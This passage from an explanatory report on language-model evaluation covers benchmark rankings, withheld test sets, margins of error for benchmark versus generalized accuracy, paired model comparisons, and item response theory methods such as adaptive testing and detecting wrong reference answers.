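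### What a ranking leaves open

A stable ranking is good evidence that one model will do better than another on similar tests, but not of how much either model knows. Suppose three models score 85%, 80% and 75% on a multiple-choice medical benchmark, but would score 60%, 55% and 50% if they had to answer without options. The ranking is the same either way, so someone can rely on it to choose between the models, but not to decide whether doctors should use any of them.

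When every model gets the same extra training before a test, the scores measure what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential. A model may come first because it already knew the most or because it learned the fastest. The researchers recommend this measure for choosing a model to adapt, and testing without extra training for judging a model that will be used as it is.

Most of the 24 benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so their agreement could also come from a shared reliance on skill at choosing options. But NQ-Open has models write their own answers to factual questions, and its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. This makes it more likely that the common ranking reflects something broader than skill at choosing options, though it could still be general language ability instead of factual knowledge.

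### Withheld test sets

Keeping test items secret is the most direct protection against contamination. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that does this. NIST (2026) describes it as a closed test environment in which models face data their developers haven't seen, with common metrics and scoring. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute their own datasets and that NIST plans to add language tasks later. For now, the programme can't be used to compare how much models know about law or medicine.

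Developers can still select their best score when the test items are secret. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same withheld set as a way for information to leak through the evaluator, even if the items stay secret. A developer who submits ten equally good versions and publishes the best result still gains about 3 points under the earlier assumptions. An evaluator can reduce this advantage by limiting submissions and publishing every result.

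Developers can still train on the task when the test items are secret, because they need to know roughly what a test involves before they enter it. Secrecy also doesn't fix any faults in the items or the scoring (see the first section), and it makes them harder for outsiders to find. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified had to read the problems and the tests to find the faults.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret when a commercial model runs only on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. After the first test, their secrecy depends on the developer not keeping them or training on them. Running the model on the evaluator's own machines avoids this, but only if the developer shares the weights.

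## From a fixed question set to the questions it stands for

Even a test that no developer has trained a model on contains only some of the questions an evaluator could have asked, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. This matters only if someone wants to know how the model would do on similar questions, not just on these.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalized this distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as the report AI 800-3.

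People who quote a score usually care about generalized accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two exceptions: a driving test with public questions, where the aim is to learn those questions, and a famous open problem, which is worth solving for its own sake.

### One average, two margins of error

The same average estimates both kinds of accuracy, but the margin of error differs. Suppose a model answers 158 of 198 questions correctly, or about 80%. (GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions.) If the questions are a random sample from a much larger population, the 95% interval for generalized accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

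$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{198}}\approx 0.056.$$

The model's accuracy on the wider population could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 85%.

Suppose the model answers each question the same way every time. A second run would again give 158 correct answers, so its accuracy on these 198 questions has no sampling error. The 5.6-point margin of error for the wider population of questions remains, because a different 198 questions might have been easier or harder.

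Most models' answers to the same question vary between runs, which adds a second source of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the two sources by splitting the variance as Romanou and colleagues did, but for repeated runs instead of changes in wording. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the variance within questions but not the variance between them.

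For example, the model might always get 138 of the questions right, always get 20 wrong, and get the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is still 158. The table gives the 95% margins in percentage points.

| What the evaluator wants to know | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 198 questions | ±3.1 | ±1.0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the wider population | ±5.6 | ±4.7 | ±4.6 |

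The usual formula, which gives a margin of 5.6 here, is right for generalized accuracy, but evaluators who use it for benchmark accuracy get a margin that is too wide. Others measure only how much the score changes between runs, which gives a margin that is too narrow for generalized accuracy. Wang criticises the intervals published with Terminal-Bench for this reason. That benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, and even with 100 tasks, an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of about 10 points for the wider population.

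Miller advises against trying to avoid the problem by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In the example, the model would then get each of the 40 uncertain questions either always right or always wrong. The score would stop changing between runs, but the margin for the wider population would stay at about 5.6 points, and more runs would no longer reduce it.

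### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose a second model takes the same test and gets 146 questions right, or 74%. The two models' intervals overlap considerably. If the models had answered different sets of questions, the difference of 6.1 points would have a margin of error of 8.3 points, so it could easily be luck.

But they answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have helped both. Miller recommends taking the difference between their marks on each question, $d_i$, which is 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they do equally well. The standard error of the average difference is

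$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose both models are right on 142 questions, only the first is right on 16, only the second is right on 4, and both are wrong on 36. The margin is then 4.4 points instead of 8.3, so the first model is probably better on the wider population too. An evaluator can't calculate the smaller margin from published averages, because they don't show which questions each model got right.

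According to Wang, two models with accuracies near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many responses lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing helps less when models disagree about which questions are hard. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 differences between models were significant, with or without pairing.

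Correcting for the number of comparisons mattered more. With 15 pairs tested, only three of the five differences remained significant. Without such a correction, chance alone will often make one model look better than another. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations.

### A simple model of the response pattern

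Comparing models one pair at a time makes limited use of the full response pattern, the record of which questions each model got right. Keller and colleagues instead fit one statistical model to all the responses, a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly are the model's ability $\theta_i$ plus an effect $b_j$ for the question:

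$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i+b_j,\qquad b_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Using their logarithm keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1, however easy the question or capable the model. A positive $b_j$ means an easy question. The question effects are called random because the method treats them as draws from a normal distribution, just as the questions are assumed to be draws from a larger population.

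Suppose model A has an ability of 1.4 and model B an ability of 0.4. The difference in their chances of answering correctly depends on the question.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ($b$ = −2) | 35% | 17% | 19 |
| Average ($b$ = 0) | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Easy ($b$ = 2) | 97% | 92% | 5 |

A set of mostly easy questions would therefore make the two models look closer than a set of questions of average difficulty would, even though neither model's ability has changed.

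A model's generalized accuracy is its chance of success averaged over the distribution of question effects. If $\sigma$ is 2, model A's generalized accuracy is about 70%, lower than its 80% on an average question, because hard questions lower its chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

Evaluators can choose which effects to treat as random. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) fitted a similar model to answers to a list of yes/no questions about each of 200 papers. It used a random effect for each paper and a fixed effect for each question, so the results can apply to other papers but not to other questions.

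This simple model assumes that all questions separate strong language models from weak ones equally well and that no answer is a guess. The models in the next section relax these assumptions.

### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied their method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a small multilingual version of MMLU). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the study, compares the resulting estimates with simple averages. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower, even when the averages used several runs per question.

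The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as that question effects are normally distributed. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. The method gives evaluators some ways to check them, and the researchers tested it on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy.

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This could happen in the earlier example if only the first model were right on 12 questions and only the second were right on 8. If each model always gave the same answer to a given question, the first would certainly be better on this benchmark, by four questions or 2.0 points. But the margin of error for the wider population of questions would be 4.4 points, so the second model could well be better there.

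The estimated question effects also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, a model that does well on questions labelled expert level hasn't necessarily passed a harder test than one that does well on questions labelled undergraduate.

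The method can also reveal differences that equal averages hide. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether an argument is valid. The models were more consistent on the penguin task than on "Formal Fallacies" when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their success varied more from question to question.

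A model could score 83% on a 100-question test by always getting the same 83 questions right, or by having an 83% chance of getting each question right. An evaluator would learn nothing new by running the test again on the first model, while the second would miss different questions each time. The inconsistency on "Formal Fallacies" may partly reflect guessing, since an unsure model has only two answers to choose between.

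### What are the questions a sample of?

All these margins for generalized accuracy assume that the questions resemble a random sample from some population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. This description is convenient for the mathematics, but a reader who wants to use the score needs to know which questions the population contains.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers and found that only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling. About two in five used convenience sampling, which means using readily available datasets, for at least some of their questions (12.3% for all of them and 27.0% for some).

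A margin of error doesn't account for bias in how the questions were chosen. Imagine that half of the questions doctors face are routine and half concern rare conditions. A model gets 90% of the routine questions right and 60% of the others, so its accuracy across all of them is 75%. If a benchmark's creators take questions from study websites and 80% of those questions are routine, the model's expected score is 84%. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2.3 points. With 10,000, it is 0.7 points, which is more misleading because the interval is narrower but still centered near 84%. A mixed model has the same problem, since it estimates the spread of difficulty from the same questions.

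Non-random selection is less harmful when the creators follow a stated rule. Bean and colleagues found that 46.2% of papers selected at least some questions this way, for example by filtering recent articles. A score can then support a claim about other questions that meet the rule, though that population may be much narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

Even a careful attempt to sample the same population again can fail. Models were less accurate on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test than on the original. With thousands of images, sampling error is far too small to explain the drop, so the old and new sets probably didn't represent quite the same population.

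The usual formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, repeats each problem in several languages. When Miller corrected for such groups in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and roughly tripled on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

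### Wrong reference answers

Sampling formulas also assume that answers are marked correctly. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and adding more questions of the same quality doesn't fix this.

Recent audits have found high error rates in difficult benchmarks, where few people can check the answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions from their own subfields. One of the benchmarks was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Of its 202 text-only questions, the physicists reviewed the 98 on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They blamed the model for only 8 of these failures and the grading software for 4. In the other 86 cases, the reference answer was wrong or the question was faulty,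 for example by leaving out a necessary assumption. At least 43% of the 202 questions were therefore defective.

After the researchers removed those 86 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score's margin of error would have been at most about 7 points.

The corrected score corresponds to about 91 correct answers out of 116, and the original to about 96 out of 202, so the score rose because the researchers removed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Removing them is reasonable if they were faulty, but any faulty questions that the model had passed stayed in. The selection may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. Claude Fable 5 trailed it by 0.3 points before the audit and by 3.0 points afterwards.

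The results for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, are more convincing. The physicists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it, and repaired the faulty ones where they could, fixing 29 and removing one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure.

Other audits have found many errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The revisions raised eight models' scores by an average of 7 to 10 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

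Easier benchmarks seem to have fewer errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. They found 63 wrong reference answers among 69 disputed questions. That is a minimum of 1.2% of all the questions, because errors outside the disputed group would have gone unnoticed.

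Even a small share of invalid questions can change a ranking when the best models answer nearly all the others correctly. According to *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original version but among the best on the revised one.

Response patterns can help find such errors so that experts don't have to check every question. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, the reference answer may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used response patterns to flag questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. People still need to check the flagged questions, since nearly one in five had no such fault. Wang warns that when models' answers vary a lot between runs, the results for any single question are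 too noisy to show reliably that the question is at fault.

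## Estimating ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers

Accuracy weights every item equally, so it doesn't depend on which ones a language model got right. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for scoring exams, uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Its statistical models predict the probability of a correct answer from the respondent's ability and the item's properties. An evaluator fits one of these statistical models to the recorded answers and reports the estimated ability instead of accuracy.

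### Three formulas for the chance of a right answer

The simplest formula comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$, and only the difference between them matters:

$$P=\sigma(\theta-b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. These probabilities come from the same formula as NIST's mixed model, except that the item term has the opposite sign.

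The two-parameter model lets items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, by giving each item a discrimination $a$:

$$P=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Under both formulas, a very weak model's chance of success approaches zero. The three-parameter model adds a lower limit $c$ to allow for guesses on multiple-choice items, its original purpose according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026):

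$$P=c+(1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Evaluators can estimate the lower limit on the probability of a correct answer separately for each item. This limit may be below the rate for random guessing if models that can't work out the answer tend to choose a plausible wrong option.

The table gives the chance of a right answer to an item of difficulty 0.

| Ability | Rasch | $a$ = 2 | $a$ = 0.5 | $a$ = 2, $c$ = 0.25 |
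|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 27% | 26% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 73% | 99% |

### Calibrating the items, then scoring a model

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the use of IRT into two phases. In the first, calibration, evaluators collect many models' answers to the items and use those answers to estimate the item values.

Nobody knows the abilities or the item values at the start, so the software must estimate both. One approach is to hold the item values fixed and find the abilities that best fit the answers, then hold those abilities fixed and find the best item values, and repeat until the estimates barely change. Items that only strong models get right end up with a high difficulty, while those that strong and weak models get right about equally often end up with a discrimination near zero.

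The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. Evaluators usually set the calibration models' average ability to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. Values beyond ±3 are then rare, according to NCME's *Module 7 Dichotomous IRT Models A Comparison* (2025), a teaching module from an American association for educational measurement. An ability of 1.2 therefore describes a model's position relative to the calibration models, not the share of a subject that it knows. Like d′, the estimate depends on an assumed curve.

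In the second phase, the evaluator keeps the item values and scores a new model. For each possible ability, the software calculates how probable the model's actual answers would be, and it chooses the ability that makes them most probable. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the model got item $j$ right and 0 if it did not. Under the two-parameter model, the estimate is the value of $\theta$ at which

$$\sum_j a_j\,y_j=\sum_j a_j\,P_j(\theta).$$

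The left side is a weighted score, in which each right answer earns points equal to the item's discrimination instead of one point. The right side is the expected weighted score for a model with ability $\theta$.

Suppose a test has eight items of difficulty 0, four with a discrimination of 2 and four with a discrimination of 0.5. The highest possible weighted score is 4 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 10. One model gets only the first four right and earns 8 points, while another gets only the last four right and earns 2. A model with an ability of 0.86 has an 85% chance on each of the first four items and a 61% chance on each of the others, so its expected score is

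$$4\times 2\times 0.85+4\times 0.5\times 0.61\approx 8.$$

The first model's estimated ability is therefore about +0.86, and by symmetry the second's is about −0.86, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

Eight items are too few for us to be confident of this difference. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.66, so the gap of 1.72 is less than twice its own standard error of 0.93. The result also depends on the discrimination values. If the last four items have low values because they test a different topic, the second model may know more about that topic.

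A model that gets every item right has no finite estimate under this procedure, because a higher ability always fits its answers better. Evaluators solve this by also accounting for how abilities are usually distributed, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

### Why harder items don't automatically count for more

When all the language models answer the same items, neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model gives more credit for right answers to hard items, though people often explain IRT that way.

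Under Rasch's formula, the probability of a whole response pattern with $r$ right answers is

$$\prod_j\frac{e^{\,y_j(\theta-b_j)}}{1+e^{\,\theta-b_j}}=\frac{e^{\,r\theta}\;e^{-\sum_j y_j b_j}}{\prod_j\left(1+e^{\,\theta-b_j}\right)}.$$

Which items the model got right affects only the factor $e^{-\sum y_jb_j}$, which doesn't depend on ability, so two models with the same raw score get the same estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, also states the converse, that if the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, the raw score carries all the information about ability only when the curve is Rasch's.

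If three items have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, a model that gets only the easiest right receives the same ability estimate as a model that gets only the hardest right. The second model's success on the hardest item is surprising evidence of high ability, but its failure on the easiest is equally surprising evidence of low ability, and the two cancel out. At any ability, the second pattern is about 55 times less probable than the first, which is a reason to check the items or look for memorised answers.

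The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the item's discrimination, and difficulty still plays no part in the weighted score. The guessing limit does bring difficulty in, but in the opposite direction to the popular explanation. Under the three-parameter model, a right answer has a weight of

$$w=\frac{a\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)}{P}.$$

If a model either knows an answer or guesses, and a guess is right with probability $c$, then $\sigma/P$ is the probability that a right answer came from knowledge. For a model of ability 0 and items with $a$ = 1 and $c$ = 0.25, the weights are as follows.

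| Difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Weight of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 91% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 63% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.17 |

An unexpected success on a very hard item counts for little because it was probably a guess.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The paper mentions that the harder items were more discriminating, which can explain the gap. But it also gives the popular explanation that the first model did better because right answers to difficult items are strong evidence of high ability. Under the three-parameter model used in the paper, difficulty alone would have lowered the first model's estimate.

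Difficulty matters when models answer different items. If two models each get half their items right, but one model's items all have difficulty 1 and the other's all have difficulty −1, their Rasch abilities are 1 and −1. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) showed in simulations that simple averages can fail badly in such cases, though it generated its data from the two-parameter model, a choice that favours IRT.

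Missing answers can create the same problem. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that reports abilities instead of averages, treats cut-off and empty responses as missing. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 returned no usable response 2.3% of the time. Its raw average was lower than at the next setting down, but its estimated ability was higher. Treating these responses as missing is fair if server errors caused them, but too generous if the model reached its output limit because it couldn't solve the problem.

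### Choosing items to suit the model

A calibrated set of items lets an evaluator predict which ones will reveal the most about a particular model. The usual measure is Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

$$I(\theta)=a^2\,P\,(1-P),\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}.$$

An item provides the most information when its difficulty equals the model's ability, which is where the result is hardest to predict. At that point, one item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 11 well-matched items with a discrimination of 2, or 178 with a discrimination of 0.5. But the high-discrimination items are useful only over a narrow range of ability. For a model two units above the item's difficulty, the information from an item with a discrimination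 of 2 falls from 1 to 0.07.

An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, chooses the most informative item, updates the estimate from the model's answer and repeats. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this method to follow models during their initial training, when developers test them repeatedly. They calibrated six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then tested saved versions of six other models, in 2,802 combinations of version and benchmark.

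The measure of validity is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its accuracy rank on another benchmark meant to test the same ability. The measure of variation is the sum of the sizes of the changes in a model's score from one saved version to the next, divided by the size of the overall change during training. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Variation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
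|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Ability from random items | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Ability from adaptive items (Fluid) | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, estimating ability instead of accuracy produced most of the improvement in rank distance, while choosing the items adaptively produced most of the fall in variation. With 50 items per benchmark, Fluid's rank distance was 8.8, slightly better than the 9.1 for accuracy on the complete benchmarks.

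The comparison of variation is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the complete benchmarks had a variation of 23.8, more than twice the figure for 500 random items, although using more items should make accuracy steadier. The likely reason is that the measure divides by overall change, so it becomes very large when a model's accuracy barely rises during training. With 100 random items, accuracy had a variation of 49.7 on MMLU but only 3.8 on HellaSwag. Fluid still reduced variation on HellaSwag to 2.0, but the true gain is probably smaller than the averages suggest.

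The adaptive test also selected fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while Fluid's sets contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the procedure seldom selects them.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Fluid gives every model the same number of items. ATLAS, which Li and colleagues first released in November 2025, stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit, after at least 30 items and at most 500. At each step, it picks at random from the five most informative items, so that different models get different items. The researchers calibrated five benchmarks with the three-parameter model, using answers from 3,467 to 4,680 language models per benchmark.

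The table compares ATLAS, with a standard-error limit of 0.1, to testing on 100 randomly chosen items. The errors show how far, on average, the estimates were from each model's ability or accuracy on the full set of calibrated items.

| Benchmark | Items ATLAS used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
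| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

On HellaSwag, ATLAS replaced 5,600 items with 41. On GSM8K, it used 30% fewer items than the random test, but its ability estimates were no better and its accuracy estimates were worse.

If the standard error were really 0.1, the average error in the ability estimates would be about 0.08. On three of the five benchmarks, it was nearly twice that, so the stated precision seems too optimistic. One possible cause is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. An adaptive test favours items with a high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by luck.

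Li and colleagues also report that 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a small move in a ranking of more than 3,000 models, and the correlations between ability and accuracy were 0.99 and 0.96. The best evidence that the ability rankings are better is that they agree more closely across related tests. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions rose from 0.50 with accuracy to 0.74 with ability. Between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions, it rose from 0.44 to 0.90.

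### Using answer probabilities and reasoning length

A right-or-wrong mark does not show how much probability a language model gave the correct option. A model that gives it 0.95 and one that gives it 0.40 both get the item right if no other option is more probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, replace the mark $y_j$ with this probability where it is available and keep the mark for other language models. They fit the same two-parameter model to both kinds of data together.

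In simulations that started with 100 models marked only right or wrong, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item values slightly more than adding 100 more models marked right or wrong. The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level instead of measuring it.

The method assumes that a model's average mark on an item equals the probability it gives the correct option. But if the correct option has a probability of 0.40 and the other three have 0.20 each, a model that always chooses the most probable option gets an average mark of 1, not 0.40. Takayama and Shimizu found this mismatch when they combined two public sets of MMLU results covering 6,544 models. For the 22 models in both sets, ability estimates tended to be higher when based on marks than on probabilities. The method also can't use probabilities from models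 that reason before answering, because there is no single probability to use.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, add a different kind of information, the length of a model's written reasoning. Psychologists use students' response times in a similar way. Alongside an ability $\theta_i$, each model gets a speed $\tau_i$, and the length $T_{ij}$ of its reasoning on item $j$ follows

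$$\log T_{ij}\sim N(\omega_j-\varphi_j\tau_i,\;\lambda_j).$$

Here $\omega_j$ reflects how much reasoning the item requires, $\varphi_j$ how strongly length depends on speed, and $\lambda_j$ the remaining variation. The method also estimates the correlation between ability and speed. If slower models are generally more able, long reasoning raises a model's estimated ability.

The researchers tested more than 80 open-weight models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and found that models with longer reasoning tended to be more able. Using reasoning length reduced the average error in predicting answers to unseen problems from 0.269 to 0.183. When they estimated abilities separately from five sets of 100 problems, using length also reduced the variance of the estimates by 14%.

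But length can also change a ranking in ways that are hard to defend. On AIME25, a set of 30 problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 got 15 right and the Instruct version got 14. Ordinary IRT ranked the Thinking model higher, while the new method ranked the Instruct model higher because its reasoning was longer. The method would penalize a model that takes a short route to the answer, and a developer could raise a model's ability estimate by making it write more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length and still get hard problems wrong, which may break the assumption that one correlation holds for all models.

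### Few models, many of them related

Exam boards can calibrate items on thousands of students, but benchmarks often have thousands of items and only a few dozen models. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary IRT gave unusable item values with 50 models. If every model fails an item, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. If every model above a certain ability gets an item right and every model below it gets it wrong, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Adding reasoning length helped considerably with 50 models but not with 75.

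In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Some traditional methods were too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were far from normally distributed, for example because the models formed clusters.

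Using more models, as ATLAS does, may not help much, because many models on public leaderboards were made by fine-tuning or merging the same few originals. Such models tend to share errors, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred independent ones. Testing one model repeatedly reduces noise without adding another model to the sample. Hofmann and colleagues left out fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, which is partly why they had only 102. Land and Bikel instead chose 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

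Evaluators can also check whether the item values work for models outside the calibration set. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC without 321 models from the Mixtral family and tested those models, the error in estimated ability at the strictest limit rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. When they calibrated it on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error rose to 0.126.

That is reassuring about small changes in the models, but not about much stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that calibration can't rank the difficulty of items that no calibration model solved, so these items all get roughly the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would quickly move a much stronger model to those items. Fixing this requires recalibrating with recent models, which again means running many of them on the full benchmark.

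### Items that are not independent

IRT assumes local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, knowing whether it got one item right doesn't help us predict whether it will get another right. Items based on the same passage or template can violate this assumption. If an evaluator accidentally included every item twice, the ability estimates would stay the same but the standard errors would shrink by 29%, even though the duplicates added no information.

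To test the assumption that a model's answers to different items are independent given its ability, researchers can subtract the predicted chance of a correct answer from each actual score and check whether the remainders are correlated between items. Li and colleagues found average correlations close to zero. Only 1.1% of item pairs in ARC exceeded their threshold of 0.20, and they concluded that dependence was limited to a small subset of pairs.

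A small share of pairs can still involve many items. The version of ARC used had 839 items, so with 1.1% of pairs linked, each item is linked to about nine others on average. The links may be concentrated in a few clusters, each of which evaluators could treat as a single item, or spread across the benchmark.

### Using misfitting items to find errors

An ability estimate inherits the faults of the items, including wrong reference answers. IRT offers a partial remedy, because items with wrong reference answers often don't fit the curve. Land and Bikel look for them with a fourth parameter, an upper limit $d$ on the chance of matching the reference answer:

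$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

They fit each item twice, once with $d$ = 1, so that success rises with ability, and once with $d$ = 0, so that it falls. If the falling curve fits better, they treat the reference answer as suspect.

Among about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 that this method ranked most suspicious were judged mislabelled, not counting items whose answer was a matter of opinion. The verdicts came mainly from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, so they could share those models' mistakes. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer, reached 91.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having item-level results, not from the more elaborate curve.

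The search also misses errors in items that every ordinary language model answered the same way. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items before fitting because the responses couldn't show whether disagreement with the reference answer rose with ability. The method will also flag a correct reference answer as an error if strong models share a misconception that weaker ones lack.

Once evaluators know which reference answers are wrong, they can look for models that match those answers too often. One reward model, which rates other models' responses, matched 78% of the wrong reference answers, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on the benchmark items or been fitted too closely to this kind of test, but evaluators can't tell which from the answers alone. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a related idea on eight safety benchmarks to detect when a model has changed without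 notice.

None of these checks can detect a flaw that most of the items share. Suppose 90 of 100 items contain clues in their answer options and the other ten require knowledge of the subject. If skill at using clues is unrelated to that knowledge, the estimated ability will mostly reflect the skill, and the ten sound items will have low discrimination. The evaluator might then remove the only items that measured knowledge of the subject. Statistical models that estimate several abilities, covered in the next section, can sometimes separate this knowledge from skill at using clues.

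## Whether the score measures the ability it is named after

Adding questions to a test makes its estimate of ability more precise, but it can't show which ability the test measures. If a test is called "medical" but its questions are full of clues to the answers, readers will mistake a precise measure of skill at using clues for a measure of medical knowledge.

### Several abilities behind one score

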